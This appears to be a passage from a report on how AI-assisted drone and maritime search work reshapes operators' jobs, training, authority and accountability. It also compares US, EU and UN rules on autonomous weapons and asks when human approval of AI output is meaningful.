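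Training may help people recognise when to doubt the software, and the cadets' results are consistent with that. But the results do not show which part of the cadets' education mattered, or whether it would help someone watching an almost empty sea. A direct test would randomly assign operators to training that includes realistic failures, then count their wrong labels, missed boats and wrongly rejected alerts over several full shifts.

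## How are crews, jobs and training being redesigned?

When software takes over finding and identifying boats, the operator's job changes to checking the software. Designers need to know what the new job involves before they can build its displays or plan its training.

Designers often start with goal-directed task analysis. They interview people who do the work about their goals, the decisions they make and the information they need for each decision. They then assign each task to a person or to software, build a rough version of the new display and watch users work with it. Designers usually repeat these steps, because a new display often creates tasks that nobody mentioned in the interviews.

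### Confirming a contact, before and after

Suppose the operator's goal is to confirm whether a radar contact is the missing boat. Interviews might produce three decisions.

| Decision | What the operator needs to know |
|---|---|
| Is it a boat? | Its shape, length and movement, and how clear the picture is |
| Is it the missing boat? | The harbour's description, the last known position and the likely drift |
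| Is the evidence good enough to report? | The age of each reading, what is still unchecked and what the rescue centre will do with the report |

The table leaves out the hand controller and the zoom button so that designers can look for other ways to supply the same information. They might then divide the work as follows, with illustrative times.

| Step | Old job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the camera and zoom in | Operator, 40 seconds | Software |
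| Measure the length and compare temperatures | Operator, 20 seconds | Software |
| Check those measurements against the picture | Not needed | Operator, 15 seconds |
| Compare the object with the harbour's description | Operator, 40 seconds | Operator, 40 seconds |
| Report | Operator writes it, 20 seconds | Operator approves a draft, 10 seconds |
| Record any software mistake | Not needed | Operator, 5 seconds on average |
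| Operator's total | 120 seconds | 70 seconds |

The software removes 70 seconds of the old work, but the two new steps add 20. A manager who counted only the removed work would expect the operator to need 50 seconds per contact, and so plan for too many contacts an hour.

Operators could test the prototype by confirming contacts from recorded searches on both the old display and the new one. The recordings should include a buoy that the software labels as a boat and a boat that it misses. Otherwise, the test would only show how well the new job works when the software is right.

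Cook and Smallman, in *Human-centered command and control of future autonomous systems*, interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems to design displays for supervisors. They worked through four groups in turn and used each group's answers to prepare the next interviews. This lets designers correct misunderstandings early, but if the first group forgets a task, the later interviews may start from a list that omits it.

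### The Smart Sensor user study

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab used goal-directed task analysis for Smart Sensor, a project in which onboard AI directs a Reaper's sensors and flight. Its poster, cleared for public release in June 2022, lists four sets of visits.

| Place | People | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March Air Force Base | Sensor operators, pilots and intelligence staff | 17 | Identify users and their information needs, check the task analysis and get reactions to a design concept |
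| Organisations that analyse data for regional military commands | Their staff | 11 | Find out what reports have to contain |
| Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base | Analysts and targeting staff | 22 | Follow the work through a whole mission, ask how far people trusted automation with each task and get reactions to outline screens |
| Langley and Holloman Air Force Bases | Analysts, their supervisors, pilots and sensor operators | 33 | Learn how work passes between roles and get reactions to a prototype |

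The participant counts add up to 83, although some people may have taken part more than once. Between November 2021 and June 2022, the designers went from a sample intelligence report to outline screens and then to an interactive mock-up.

They asked which tasks people wanted to keep doing by hand, how much automation they preferred for the others, and what explanations would help them trust the machine's decisions. They also designed a different display for each role, limiting what each user could see or change. On the patrol aircraft, for example, the sensor operator might see every doubtful radar mark, while the rescue coordinator would see only contacts the operator had confirmed. Other features were meant to make the machine's errors easier to notice and correct.

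The designers also introduced a "competency" measure, which adjusts the software's confidence for how well its training prepared it for the task. Suppose a network was trained on thousands of daylight pictures but only 30 thermal ones, and it labels a thermal picture of a cold hull at dusk "boat" with a score of 0.9. A confidence display would show 0.9, but a competency display should warn that the network was trained on few such pictures. The poster gives no formula for the measure.

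It also gives no task-by-task results, so an outside designer can't tell whether operators wanted to keep the camera, labelling or reporting tasks for themselves, or whether pilots and analysts disagreed. It has no error rates or completion times either, which makes it more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about which tasks to automate.

In the same month, Colonel Nicole Ruff-Lehman of the Reaper programme set out her plan for operators to supervise and take over complex problems, while software would relieve pilots, sensor operators and analysts of routine work. "We're not looking to replace human operators," she said in the CDAO announcement. She didn't define "complex". The interviews may have shown which problems operators would call complex, but only the poster is public.

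Analysts may face a larger change than operators because the software was designed to report its findings without analysts on the ground. At least 33 of the 83 participants came from the organisations that do this analysis.

### Four changes to the crew

A supervisor can still have a lot to check. Major Lucas Ziller, a US infantry officer, described his brigade's deployment to the US Central Command area in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. At one launch site, one computer could take in up to 20 sensor feeds. Ziller expects specialists to check the most important detections, settle conflicting reports and decide which feeds get the limited computing power. If each of the 20 feeds raised 3.6 alerts an hour, the rate for the high threshold in the earlier example, and each alert took 90 seconds to check, every hour of alerts would require 108 minutes of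 checking. Three people would have to share the alerts to stay below the 70 percent workload limit.

Some designers want one pilot to manage several unmanned aircraft from the cockpit during flight. Ernst and colleagues argue that this new role requires a new interface. They cite a review of 27 papers on controlling drone swarms, which found that increasing automation and adapting displays to the user and mission seemed to reduce workload and improve situation awareness.

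In a US Army simulation, a crew of 13 soldiers spent two weeks operating a crewed control vehicle, two robotic ground vehicles, an aircraft and smaller drones against human-controlled opponents, according to Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). The soldiers' workload ratings stayed stable as the missions became more complex, though they were also gaining practice, which could have hidden some of the extra demand. The result supports giving a trained team a mixed group of vehicles, but it doesn't show how many aircraft one person could supervise.

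Analysis software on board the aircraft saves analysts from watching every hour of video, but somebody still has to act on its reports. Panels at an Army summit in February 2026 warned that small units with drones were finding targets faster than existing procedures could rank them and pass them on (Hamilton, 2026, *Army summit presents lessons learned, identifies hurdles of the drone dominant future*). Software that reports directly from the aircraft could add to this backlog. A coast guard that moves analysis on board would therefore need to redesign the rescue coordinator's job too.

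On small drones, one person already works as both pilot and sensor operator. The Reaper has a separate person for each job, and an instructor in DVIDS's *49th OG trains sensor operators, produces instructors* calls the sensor operators "the eyes". If software flew the circles around the missing boat, one person might manage both jobs on the patrol aircraft for most of the night. But if another aircraft approached just as the boat slipped behind a swell, that person would have two urgent tasks and nobody else in the control station to give a second opinion on the picture.

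### The US Air Force broadens its training

In 2009, the US Air Force created a separate career for enlisted sensor operators (SatNews, 2009). Their course trained more than 4,700 people for the Reaper and two other aircraft. Its last class, of 13 students, graduated on 14 February 2025 (Worrell, 2025, *Final Basic Sensor Operator Course class graduates at JBSA-Randolph*).

The old course prepared students mainly for the Reaper, including its data links and weapons. Its replacement, the Multi-Domain Operations Aviator Course, isn't tied to one aircraft, and its graduates go to seven aircraft and crew roles. Worrell writes that it covers radar, networks, communications and enemy threats in more depth. Students still practise with student pilots in a simulator.

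The Air Force has ended the course, but it still needs people to operate the Reaper's sensors. *New Mexico-based Airmen operate MQ-9 Reapers at Exercise Zia Sunbird in Michigan* (Teichmann) describes a July exercise that supported training for student pilots and sensor operators. The broader career also makes it easier to move between jobs. In January 2026, a special operations squadron advertised a post open to people from any enlisted aviator specialty, according to the New Jersey National Guard's *Multi-Domain Operations Aviator Craftsman* (2026).

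This flexibility could soon matter because the Air Force is speeding up plans for a cheaper successor to the Reaper after combat losses (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses*). Sensor operators who know only the Reaper would have more to relearn. But students on a broad course may get less practice with each sensor, so their units would have to teach them more later.

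Worrell's list of subjects does not include AI. According to *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026), a RAND report proposes "stackable certificates" for AI skills. Staff would earn these short qualifications over time, so they could learn about new software without changing careers.

### The US Army combines flying and repair

Until recently, the US Army trained one group of soldiers to operate its tactical drones and another to repair them. It is now retraining both groups as tactical unmanned aircraft system specialists (15X). Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026) explains that larger aircraft such as the retired Shadow needed separate specialists, while one soldier can fly and maintain most small drones.

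*The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the 15X course lasts 15 weeks and had produced more than 250 graduates by the end of August 2026. The Army expects to train 770 by the end of the year and plans to have 2,000 to 3,000 in total. Colonel Michael Gourgues, whose brigade runs the training, wants each graduate to be a "jack of all trades" who can learn a new system in hours. His instructors change the material for every class and still debate how much time to give each type of drone.

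If the 15-week course ran 40 hours a week and covered ten aircraft equally, students would have 60 hours for each, including assembly, repair and night flying. Speakers at the Army summit also expected 15X soldiers to coordinate airspace, handle explosives and advise commanders. Brigadier General Ken Cole encouraged units to use the new soldiers as they saw fit, because the Army was still defining the job.

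Small Wars Journal describes a similar merger for missile defence crews, in which soldiers have to learn both computer-based and mechanical work. It warns of higher workload and burnout but gives no measurements. The 15X job could create the same difficulty, because skill at replacing a motor doesn't help a soldier judge a doubtful thermal image.

The Army is also creating more specialised jobs. Ten warrant officers became its first robotics technicians in October 2026, after a 19-week course on programming, building and repairing robotic systems and using them in operations. Special forces teams had no room for this work alongside their existing duties, and their command's chief warrant officer said it "cannot be an additional task" (Military Times, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*, 2026). The Army has announced a separate career path for officers that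 covers AI and includes support for robots (U.S. Army, *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers*).

### A career or an added duty?

Many soldiers still fly drones alongside another job. In September 2025, 30 soldiers at Fort Leonard Wood took a five-day course on a small quadcopter, according to DVIDS's *Fort Leonard Wood Soldiers train to become UAS operators*. One, a drill sergeant, hoped to use the quadcopter to show recruits gaps in their defences.

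Ziller argues that part-time drone work is no longer enough because of AI. The aircraft may be easier to fly, but soldiers also have to follow software updates, recognise when an algorithm is performing badly and keep the network running. In the Modern War Institute's *Want to Maximize Drone Integration in Close Combat?*, three officers from the 101st Airborne Division call for a drone specialty inside the infantry. They argue that both drone and infantry skills fade without practice, and that a soldier who tries to maintain both may master neither. During a large exercise, their battalion trained four-person drone teams to the standard of reconnaissance squads because the teams had to travel far, stay hidden and keep in radio contact.

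The three officers also respond to people who think drones change too quickly to support a career. They argue that the Army could define the specialty by its purpose, such as reconnaissance, and change the equipment as needed. They disagree with the suggestion that units could create drone sections instead of a new career, because a section gives people a place to work but doesn't settle who recruits, certifies or promotes them.

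They and Ziller rely mainly on their own units' experience and the war in Ukraine. Neither article compares the results of dedicated crews with those of part-time ones. The case for dedicated crews is strongest for long reconnaissance missions, which can take a soldier away from their main job. It is weaker for a quick look over a hill, and all three officers would keep basic drone flying as a skill for every infantry soldier.

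Other countries combine expertise and simple controls in different ways. The Ukrainian crews described earlier specialise in a particular location, while Belgium's HADRON project plans different controls for novices and experts. Simple controls may let part-time operators launch a drone safely, but they still have to learn when an "enemy" label might be wrong.

Civilian services have to make the same choice, often with fewer people. Suppose a volunteer mountain rescue team can afford 24 hours of drone training flights a year, shared equally among its trained members. Each trained member has a 40 percent chance of being free for a given call, independently of the others. The team wants two trained people at each search, one to fly and one to watch the camera.

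| Trained members | Flying practice each | Chance that at least one is free | Chance that at least two are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 hours a year | 78% | 35% |
| 6 | 4 hours a year | 95% | 77% |
| 12 | 2 hours a year | 99.8% | 98% |

Three specialists would each get more practice than twelve trained people, but two of them would be free for only about a third of the calls. A group of twelve could nearly always provide a crew, but each member would get only two hours of practice a year, which is very little for a search in wind and darkness. Software that flies the search pattern makes the larger group more practical, since members can also practise judging recorded pictures at home. A fire service with full-time shifts could instead place a specialist on each shift and teach everyone else the basics.

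What pilots need to practise also depends on the job. In the NASA wildfire experiment, most pilots working without the software assistant failed to act on a draining battery. A fire service that has one pilot supervise several drones should therefore train pilots to fly and to spot one failing drone among several normal ones.

### Learning to judge and correct the software

Operators need to know when the software is likely to fail, and they can learn this from recordings made in different conditions. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of small boats in daylight but 60 percent of cold hulls at dusk. Trainees could search recordings from both conditions, compare their results with the software's, and learn to spend more time on the unprocessed picture as it gets dark.

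Operators also have to turn a mission into priorities that software can follow. An instructor could ask trainees to write instructions for a recorded boat search, then run the sensor planner with those instructions. If a trainee tells the planner to check every unexplained radar mark before continuing the search, it may spend an hour on wave echoes. The trainee can then limit the checks to marks that have lasted for several radar sweeps.

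Operators may also supply the corrections that engineers use to retrain the software. The Smart Sensor designers planned rapid retraining on the aircraft, but only for users with special permission. That restriction makes sense, because one operator's mistaken correction could otherwise affect every later flight. A useful error report would include the original picture, the software's answer, and the operator's answer with the evidence for it, such as "buoy, confirmed by daylight camera at 400 metres".

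Operators can report only the mistakes they notice. In ten hours at the low alert threshold from the earlier example, the operator could report about 200 false alarms, but probably not the one boat that the software missed. If engineers retrain the software mainly on these reports, it may learn to raise fewer alerts and miss more boats. To prevent this, analysts would have to search some recordings in which the software raised no alert and add any boats they find to the training data.

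### Keeping manual skills

Ruff-Lehman's plan relies on people who can take manual control when a problem is complex. The first supervisors learned the work by doing it every day, but later recruits may never have tracked a boat manually for a whole night. Suppose an operator used to steer the camera to 30 contacts per flight and now takes over for only one. At three flights a week, the operator goes from 90 manual searches to three, which are probably the hardest ones.

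Crews could set aside half an hour of each ten-hour flight for manual work during quiet periods, although a simulator would be safer for practising failures. Besides steering, operators also need to practise finding a weak echo by adjusting the radar's gain, predicting where a hidden boat will reappear, and matching ships to AIS broadcasts without the software.

Some old skills are useful because equipment can fail in ways that software cannot fix. At the Army summit, speakers discussed jamming in Ukraine that blocks satellite navigation. Lieutenant Colonel Mary-Kate Shuster concluded that the Army would "need to have Soldiers that can read maps".

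## Who has authority over decisions the AI prepares?

When AI does part of the work, technical control, formal authority and responsibility can easily fall to different people. Technical control is the ability to make something happen, such as turning the camera. Formal authority is the right to decide whether it should happen, and responsibility is the duty to answer for the result. A skilled operator may see that the software has found the wrong boat but have no right to continue the search, because that decision belongs to the coordinator at the rescue centre, who may never have seen the radar picture.

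### Control, authority and responsibility in the boat search

A coast guard might divide four decisions like this.

| Decision | Who or what carries it out | Who has the authority | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the camera to the next mark | The software | The sensor operator | The sensor operator |
| Delete a mark as a wave echo | The software | The sensor operator | The operator, and the software's maker if it hid a known fault |
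| Fly closer to a contact | The autopilot | The pilot | The pilot |
| End the search | The aircraft and lifeboat crews, who turn back | The rescue coordinator | The coordinator and the coast guard |

Technical control can pass to someone else without authority passing with it. If a coast guard ship's crew takes over the camera, they can point it anywhere, but they still have no authority to end the search.

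Suppose the software labels a pale hull "missing boat" and drafts a report. The operator approves the draft while four other alerts are waiting, and the coordinator calls the lifeboat home. But the hull belongs to another boat. The coordinator had the authority to recall the lifeboat but could not check the label. The operator could have checked it but had little time, and the engineer who set the alert threshold took no part in the search. An inquiry could easily blame the operator, whose name is on the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

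It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it could have known and changed. The operator would be responsible for not looking at the picture, the coordinator for not asking what was still unchecked, and the coast guard for giving one operator too many alerts. How a court would divide the blame depends on the country.

### How software shapes a decision before anyone makes it

When the same picture supports both "missing boat" and "pale boat, about eight metres, name not legible", the choice of label affects which decision the coordinator thinks they are making. A coordinator who reads the first label has to decide whether to end the search, while one who reads the second has to decide whether to send the lifeboat for a closer look.

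A ranking can remove options. Suppose the software ranks twelve contacts in a search for a missing boat, and the operator has time to check five before the aircraft must refuel. The operator may choose any five but will probably take the top five. If the boat is among those in 80 percent of searches, the ranking effectively rules it out in the other 20 percent before the operator checks any contact.

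The operator could use one of the five looks to check the ranking. If the boat is in the top four 75 percent of the time, checking those four and a random one of the other eight would find it 75 + 25/8 = 78 percent of the time. That is two percentage points less than checking the top five, but over many flights the crew would learn how often real boats rank near the bottom.

If a report doesn't mention that the sensors missed part of the search area, a coordinator who ends the search will unknowingly leave that water unsearched.

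In military work, the same kind of preparation can lead to an attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Current US policy defines weapon systems differently.

### The rules for weapons

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition covers such systems even when an operator supervises them and can stop them.

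A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and prioritise possible targets and cue the operator to them, as long as the operator still decides which to select. A system could therefore prepare nearly the whole decision and remain semi-autonomous, even if the operator accepted its first suggestion every time.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised systems that defend ships, bases and other assets against sudden attacks, provided they target objects and not people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

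On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public, though one may have replaced the 2023 text since this report was written. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions because people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

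The US military also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the new text describes an expected move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible if the doctrine describes the future and the official described current practice.

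Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules. A House bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A Senate bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but does not explain what that judgment involves, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the bills' path through Congress as uncertain.

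Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. An expert group adopted a set of "elements of an instrument" by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations meeting. The elements are not binding. The United States and Russia pushed for late changes, including to the section on human judgment and control, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that the text was "substantially diluted in the last hours".

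The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, so it would not cover an unarmed camera aircraft.

In November 2026, the convention's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a treaty.

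### Which rules cover surveillance without a weapon?

Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed aircraft and systems that are not weapon systems. Recognition software could therefore come under the directive when it cues targets for a Reaper's missiles, but not when it runs on an unarmed aircraft, even if that aircraft's report leads somebody else to attack.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI more broadly. States that endorse it agree to keep the technology auditable and to train its users well enough to judge its output and limit automation bias, but the declaration isn't legally binding. The June 2026 memorandum also covers more than weapons. It requires US national security agencies to respect civil liberties when they use AI, rules out unlawful surveillance and keeps commanders and agency heads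 accountable.

US Coast Guard searches fall under the AI policy of the Department of Homeland Security, the Coast Guard's parent department. The policy requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as health and safety. Software whose report could end a rescue would probably qualify. But the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the policy if the exception is documented and lawful.

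The European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

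The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that sets priorities for sending emergency services and software that detects people for border control. Looking for a lost boat is not on the list, but a detector used for that could be high-risk if it also decided which of two drifting boats should get the lifeboat first, or if a border agency used it to find migrants.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a navy lends its software to a civil rescue service, the Act can apply to that use. The table compares how the rules apply to three kinds of flight.

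| Rule | Armed military aircraft | Unarmed military surveillance | Civil boat search |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for the weapon system | No | No |
| US memorandum of June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not normally |
| Political Declaration, not binding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Convention text of September 2026, not binding | Only if the weapon can select and attack targets by itself | No | No |
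| US Homeland Security policy | No | No | Yes, for high-impact AI in a US Coast Guard search |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Only for high-risk uses |

Privacy and data protection laws can also apply to a civil aircraft's cameras, whether or not it uses AI.

### What people can decide before the link fails

When the link is lost, the crew still has authority but can no longer control the aircraft. They can rely only on the limits they set before the flight or before contact ended.

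| Limit | Example from the boat search | What nobody can correct during the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay inside the search box | The boat drifts out of the box |
| Object types | Follow only hulls 6 to 10 metres long | The software measures the boat as 5 metres and leaves it |
| Time | Go back to scanning after an hour over one boat | The lifeboat is ten minutes away when the hour ends |
| Conditions for return | Fly home when fuel reaches a set reserve | Fog has closed the home airfield |

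If the boat is 1 kilometre from the edge of the box and drifts towards it at half a metre per second, it will cross the edge after 33 minutes. The coordinator would probably want the aircraft to follow, but cannot change the limit. The crew could prepare by allowing the aircraft to follow a probable boat up to 3 kilometres beyond the box, if the airspace is clear.

When the link returns, the software should also show the operator where the aircraft has been, what it did and which decisions are waiting before it starts anything new. Otherwise, the operator may approve the next step without knowing that the camera switched to a different boat during the outage.

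With an armed aircraft, these limits can affect who gets hurt. Commanders might restrict a weapon to one type of vehicle, in one valley, until noon. If the link breaks, nobody can call off the attack when an ambulance arrives or the vehicle's crew tries to surrender. Under the US directive, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits must end it or get more input from the operator, and only the first is possible without a link.

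The limits also affect how the weapon is classified. The directive treats a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group that an operator can select, but a model of tank is too general to count as one. A weapon sent to find any tank of one model would therefore be autonomous, even if the operator had set its limits carefully.

The directive's 2012 version had a separate rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft. If the communications link failed, the weapons were not allowed to select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version does not repeat this rule, but a weapon designed to select and attack such targets would count as autonomous and usually need senior approval.

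### The Swedish demonstration

In January 2026, a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden, found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. The drone came from BAE Systems Bofors and its onboard AI from Scaleout Systems, a company in Uppsala.

TechRadar reported that people set the mission and its limits and pressed a button to start it, while a pilot stood by and did not intervene. It still described the whole process as involving no human. The software had technical control of the search, the choice of target and the strike. People kept the authority to start the mission and could apparently have stopped it.

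The link stayed up throughout, so the demonstration did not test what the drone would do without one. BAE Systems Bofors' announcement of the event did not mention the strike, and the report does not give the number of runs or wrong choices. The demonstration is good evidence that a small drone can carry out these steps on a prepared range, but it provides little evidence of whether the drone would make the right choice among civilian vehicles on a road.

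### Ukraine: use and claims

In a September 2026 Salon article, Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, reviewed Ukraine's and Russia's use of such drones. The best-supported cases involve AI that recognises objects, navigates or guides a drone in the last part of its flight. In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone lost its link and guided itself to a target its operator had already selected, probably a Russian tank.

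In July 2026, a Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians. People had chosen the station as the target area, and software picked the exact point to hit.

The evidence for drones that choose their own targets is less direct. Russia reportedly introduced a drone called the V2U in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts who examined wreckage found a computer suited to AI software, and versions recovered late that year had no external communications equipment. This suggests that no operator could have controlled those versions after launch, but analysts cannot tell from wreckage how the software chose a particular target.

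Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in July 2026 that his country had struck occupied Crimea with a drone that chose targets without a radio link. He gave no date for the strike and said Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. Fully autonomous Ukrainian drones also reportedly killed soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier, but according to other reports, people had programmed those drones in advance, so it is unclear whether the software chose whom to attack.

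Assessments from 2025 that described AI as helping only with the last stretch of a flight are therefore out of date. But McAuliffe found no reliable count of drones with autonomous functions. The reports suggest they are a small share of the millions both sides have used, and neither side had deployed the most advanced ones in large numbers.

### Should a person approve every consequential decision?

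Ukraine's defence ministry requires people to verify targets in the "final stages of interception", according to McAuliffe. The main argument for such a rule is that the facts can change until the last moment. A soldier may surrender, or a bus may stop beside the target, and a person may recognise the importance of something the designers did not anticipate. The rule also means that an identifiable person could have refused. McAuliffe worries that military pressure will push people out of decisions about proportionate force and harm to civilians.

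Critics can reply that enemies jam radio links, so a drone that always needed final approval would often fail. A ship under attack from many missiles may also have no time to wait for approval. Consequential decisions are also hard to identify. A single camera move looks minor, but it may determine whether anyone finds the boat.

Others would have people set limits and supervise the system. Russian officials describe human control as the ability to alter a system, deactivate it or restrict its targets, without emphasising that a person must verify each target. The US directive also allows weapons that work within limits of time and area. People can set such limits calmly, with maps and legal advice, and the limits still apply when the link fails. Restricting a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for an hour might protect civilians better than having a tired operator approve each target in four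 seconds.

But a commander's limits describe places and types of object, and the person inside a vehicle may not be the one the commander intended to target. The Zaporizhzhia strike shows that a target area chosen by people can still contain civilians, although people also chose the petrol station as a target. Operators also can't supervise the aircraft when the communication link fails.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. For those other weapons, it could accept limits instead of a separate approval for every attack. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a binding agreement, according to LB.ua's Ukrainian-language report *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

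### When approval is only a formality

Article 36, a British organisation that helped popularise the phrase "meaningful human control", argued in 2014 that pressing a fire button because a computer indicates it isn't enough unless the person also understands the situation. On this view, approval without that understanding can be worse than openly automatic action, because it makes a machine's choice look like a human one. The patrol aircraft's operator reaches the workload limit at about 28 alerts an hour. If the software sent 200 an hour, most approvals would be guesses influenced by automation bias.

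A commander could answer that the service can control how many alerts each person handles. It can add staff, raise the alert threshold or ask for approval only when an action is hard to undo. Even hurried reviewers catch some mistakes. These are good reasons to keep human approval, but only if somebody limits how many decisions each person must review.

Official phrases about human oversight do not define how much review is enough. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, compares "appropriate human oversight" in Britain with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, delegates in Geneva were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). None of these phrases sets a minimum time for a review or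 a maximum number of targets per reviewer.

### Records that would show real review

An approval in a log proves only that somebody pressed a button. To judge whether the person reviewed the decision, an investigator would need to know:

- what the screen showed at that moment, including the label, the score and any conflict between sensors
- whether the person opened the original picture, and for how long
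- how many other decisions were waiting
- whether the person had the authority and enough time to refuse
- who set the limits and thresholds, and which version of the software was running
- how often the software was wrong, according to a later check of the recordings

Suppose an operator approves all 300 labels that the software proposes in a ten-hour flight. The log records 15 minutes of review in total, or three seconds per label. Analysts then check the recordings and find 15 wrong labels. The review added nothing to accuracy because the operator rejected none of them, whereas an operator who caught 80 percent of such mistakes would have rejected 12.

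Without the analysts' check, the log would not show whether the operators had examined the labels carefully. Approving all 300 labels would have been correct if the software had made no mistakes, and three seconds may be enough to recognise a large red buoy. A target for rejections would not ensure careful checking, because operators could meet it by rejecting correct labels.

The US directive requires that relevant personnel be able to audit the technology and data sources, but outsiders rarely see the results. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Since 2025, Congress has added a provision on notifying it of waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. A waiver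 notice can show that a weapon skipped the senior review, but not whether an operator looked at the picture before approving an attack.
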